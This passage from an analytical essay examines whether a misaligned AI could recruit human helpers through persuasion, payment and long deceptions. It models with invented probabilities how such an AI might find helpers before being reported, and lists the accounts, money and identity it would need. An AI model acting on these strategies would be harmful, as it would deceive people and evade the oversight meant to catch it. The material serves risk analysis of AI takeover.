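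An AI that can pay people might not need their affection. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong post, describes an informal test of this by the newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. He opened a bet on whether other users could persuade him to settle it as "yes" by the end of June, and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". He would have put his chance of holding out at about 80%.

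A couple of hundred people placed bets. Some threatened him with bad ratings, one threatened to cut off his own toes, and several offered cat pictures. He gave in on the last day. By then, users had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and a man called Tony had written to him daily for weeks and met him in person. He thinks people might have made about half of the donations anyway.

The test involved only one man, who could decide for himself what counted as being persuaded and had very little to lose by giving in. It still shows that money and persistence can achieve much of what people attribute to clever words. He also noticed that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. This happened because the people who had bet on "no" could see what was going on. Nobody has bet against Tom in a private correspondence, and Booth's sisters pushed back without success.

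The evidence for the second premise comes largely from the week-long experiment with a hidden AI and from the dating apps. Neither covers a friendship of many months or a request that would seriously harm the person who agreed to it. This gap matters less to a criminal, who can have the AI build the friendship and an experienced colleague make the request.

### Why help adds up less easily than money

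A fraudster who takes $500 from each of 100 victims ends up with as much as one who takes $50,000 from a single victim. Help doesn't always add up like this. A thousand people who would each sign a petition can't do the work of one laboratory technician. So reaching many people is useful to an AI with its own aims only if many small favours together achieve something it wants, or if it can search a large population for the few people who are both willing and well placed to help.

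The people willing to help an AI may seldom be the ones well placed to do so. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, with several talented people attached to it who work well together because they all trust it as an intermediary. But the commenter adds that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful seem surprisingly resistant to falling for chatbots, though this is only an impression from reading people's posts.

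A large number of users could make up for this kind of mismatch. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI has 100 million users, 1% of them would do it a serious favour, and one in 1,000 has access to something important. If the two traits are unrelated, 1,000 users have both. If people with access are only a tenth as likely to be willing, 100 users have both. The AI would still have to find those 100 without alarming the others. A popular assistant would also have a big advantage over an unknown AI that had to write to strangers, most of whom would never reply.

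The post's own proposal is more ambitious. An AI could support many would-be leaders, drop those who got nowhere and put more effort into those who made progress, until one of them controlled a country. The writer argues that this must be possible because human dictators have risen from obscurity. A friend objected that many people compete for power and that societies resist attempts to seize it. A computer can be hacked suddenly, whereas a country usually has time to react.

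The friend's objection is good because the historical examples are all people who succeeded, and the post accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many candidates would help an AI only if their failures didn't reveal who was behind them. The candidates' rivals would presumably have AI advisers too. Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that AIs controlled by many different people would keep each other in check. He replies that this fails if the AIs cooperate with each other against people, which is one of his important assumptions.

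### What a helper can do

Criminals mainly need their victims to pay, and many do. Victims can also be useful in other ways. For example, Elizabeth, the woman Booth tracked down, had unknowingly been passing on other people's money.

Helpers with no special access can do more than one might expect. Christina Chapman needed only a house and an internet connection to run her laptop farm. People with valuable access, such as Kevin Mallory and Lasse Collin, can do even more. These cases are reasonable evidence that a remote correspondent can get important help. But governments planned the operations involving Chapman and Mallory, and probably the one involving Collin, and no AI has yet done anything comparable on its own behalf.

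How much an AI can do with people's help depends mostly on its abilities other than conversation. An AI that needs only two laboratory assistants to do something terrible must already know how to do it. If it knew no more than its helpers, it would need many more of them, in better positions. So modest social skill may be enough, but only for an AI that is very capable in other ways.

Helpers also have their own interests. They can take the money and do nothing, do the job badly, or lose their nerve, and an AI that communicates only by text can't visit them to check. In the trust game, many people who received a stranger's money returned little or none of it. An AI that trusted people too readily could be cheated in the same way.

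### Who complies first, and who reports first?

Suppose an AI approaches 100 people who each have access to something it wants. Each complies with probability 1% and reports the approach with probability 5%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance that nobody reports is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

So the AI would probably find a helper, but somebody would almost certainly report it. If nobody both complies and reports, the chance of finding a helper without being reported is 0.95¹⁰⁰ − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.4%.

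That result assumes that the AI writes to all 100 people whatever happens. If it instead approached them one at a time and stopped as soon as anyone agreed, the order of events would matter. With a compliance probability *p* and a reporting probability *r*, the chance that *k* people comply before anyone reports is:

(*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*))ᵏ

If the AI needs one helper, this comes to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The table shows how the answer changes with other invented numbers. The last column assumes that the AI never runs out of people to approach.

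| Case | Complies | Reports | Helpers needed | At least one of 100 complies | None of 100 reports | Enough helpers before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 5% | 1 | 63% | 0.6% | 17% |
| Same people, bigger plan | 1% | 5% | 3 | 63% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| More receptive people | 5% | 2% | 1 | 99% | 13% | 71% |
| Smaller requests | 10% | 1% | 10 | Almost 100% | 37% | 39% |
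| Alert staff, serious request | 0.1% | 20% | 1 | 10% | Almost 0% | 0.5% |

Selecting receptive people makes the largest difference in the table because it both raises compliance and lowers reporting. Intelligence services already do this, as Dickson Yeo's handlers did. But selection requires information about people, and the most receptive ones may have no useful access.

A small favour seems innocent, so more people agree to it and fewer report it. But the AI then needs more favours, and a single report could reveal the pattern. If it needed 30 favours instead of the ten in the table, at the same rates, its chance of getting them all before the first report would fall from 39% to about 6%.

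The example assumes that one report ends the attempt, which is too optimistic. Few of the scams in Gallup's survey reached the federal authorities, and the police can dismiss people who do come forward. Suppose investigators act only after connecting three reports. With 100 people and a 5% reporting rate, there is still an 88% chance of at least three reports. But if the reports go to different police forces and employers who never compare them, the AI can carry on. The city in Oregon recovered its $6 million because a bank had connected the payment with an earlier victim's complaint.

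The assumption that people decide independently also matters, because an AI that used the same cover story with everyone would tend to succeed or fail everywhere at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the story is flawless and nobody reports it, and a 50% chance that it has a flaw that makes each person report it with probability 10%. The average reporting rate is still 5%, but the chance that all 100 approaches go unreported rises from 0.6% to 50%.

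No study has measured these probabilities for an AI approaching people with valuable access. The closest cases involve human recruiters. MI5 eventually learned of thousands of approaches to people in Britain, so a campaign on that scale does attract attention, but Jia Tan went unnoticed until the back door was in place. We can't estimate from such cases how many attempts stay hidden.

Exposure is also much less of a threat to criminals than it might be to an AI with its own aims. Victims usually complain after they have paid, if at all, and a gang that loses one false identity can invent another. One credible report about an AI could lead its developer to withdraw it everywhere.

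Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the AIs to a population on the brink of revolt, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks and waits for a chance to rise together. The comparison fits a very large number of AIs that are already part of the economy and can wait, but not a lone AI that needs its first few helpers and would have to take its biggest risks while it was weakest.

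### Where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit of what is possible with this kind of persuasion.

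They also criticise the usual tests of persuasion because the participants have little to lose. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The same criticism applies to the later experiments in which AI beat debate champions and professional fundraisers, so those experiments did not test this prediction about self-interest.

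The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that persuasion must have a limit but sees no reason why that limit should be at the human level. It argues that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs. However, a commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that persuading others has long helped people to have children, so evolution may have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics.

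This dispute matters less than it seems to, because the five premises require an AI only to match a trained person. The argument still works even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit. They mention limited patience as a minor human weakness that their prediction might have to allow for. It probably is minor in a single conversation, but it may be the most important difference between a person and a machine over a year of evenings with 10,000 people like Maria.

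Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the last two premises is more serious. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and think society can stop a capable AI from gaining much power. Companies can limit each employee and program to the access they need, monitor what they do, and make important actions reversible. These measures work the same way whether a criminal, a spy or an AI deceived the employee. Narayanan and Kapoor also think an organisation would give an AI important responsibilities only after it had behaved well in less important ones.

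Real organisations apply such measures unevenly. KnowBe4 caught its fake employee quickly, but hundreds of other companies employed workers from Chapman's scheme. Good behaviour in a junior role is also weak evidence of trustworthiness, because the person may be waiting for a better opportunity, as Jia Tan was. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem, and think engineers can learn to detect deception by AI, partly with the help of other AI.

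The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary precautions would fail against an AI far more capable than people. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects you from everyone except Israel's intelligence service, and nothing will stop that. It argues that organisations facing such opponents also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal, so developers should make sure that an AI doesn't want to harm people.

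That reply is reasonable for a vastly superior AI, but accepting it means giving up the claim that modest skill would be enough. Second signatures and access limits would stop many attempts by an AI only about as able as a good human intelligence officer, as they already do with human officers. How much protection they offer therefore depends on how capable the AI is at everything besides winning trust.

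Catastrophic misalignment is a disaster caused by an AI acting against its developers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle the question. The AI Futures Project objects that people treated the coronavirus much the same way in early 2020, when waiting for certainty was a mistake.

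The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people want, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if, within a decade, companies deployed AI that matched the best humans at virtually everything.

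A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They call resilience, roughly the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Slow organisations can reduce the danger or add to it. A strong AI would have less to control if hospitals took years to adopt AI, but it would also have more time to recruit people if police took years to connect reports.

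### What an AI needs besides conversation

An AI could write excellent messages and still have no account to send them from and no money to pay anyone. The table lists five things a long deception usually requires, with evidence on what AI systems can do and how criminals make up for what the systems can't.

| Requirement | What AI systems have managed | How criminals supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Wrote on WhatsApp and social media through access that people had arranged | Register accounts themselves, or run the whole platform |
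| Money | Attracted speculators' money, in one unusual case | Use what earlier victims paid |
| Identity | Invent a convincing life story, but not a real person's documents | Steal identities or pay people to lend theirs |
| Memory over months | Recalled a week of conversation with added software, but made mistakes | Keep saved messages and daily reports |
| Voice and video | Produced realistic faces and voices, but spoken conversation often gave them away in early 2026 | Use face-swapping software or hire people for live calls |

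Truth Terminal is an unusual case. It is an experimental AI that the researcher Andy Ayrey built from a freely downloadable model and allowed to post on X with limited autonomy. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token, and by October 2024 some people considered it the first AI millionaire. It attracted a lot of money through public attention, rather than by persuading individual people to hand over their savings. It also depended on Ayrey, who decided how much freedom it had. Luck and fashion played such a large part that another AI could hardly count on repeating its success.

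Memory is probably the easiest of the five to improve, since software can store and search old messages. Using them well is harder, because Tom would have to notice in October that a new story contradicted what he told Maria in March. In the week-long experiment, an apology was enough when the AI forgot a name, but apologies will eventually stop working for a correspondent who keeps forgetting his own daughter's name.

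Establishing an identity is harder, because other people control the checks. A false name is enough to play a word game, but a bank or an employer may want documents, a face on camera or fingerprints, which is why North Korean workers now pay Americans to provide them. Karnofsky points out that some services ask for much less, and that a customer can usually rent computing power without appearing in person.

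A criminal gang can supply all five from the start and needs the AI only for the writing. An AI with no human backers would have to acquire them, but one helper could provide several at once, such as a bank account, a real identity and a face for video calls. The first helper would therefore be worth more to it than any later one, but would probably also be the hardest to recruit, because the AI could offer only conversation at that stage.
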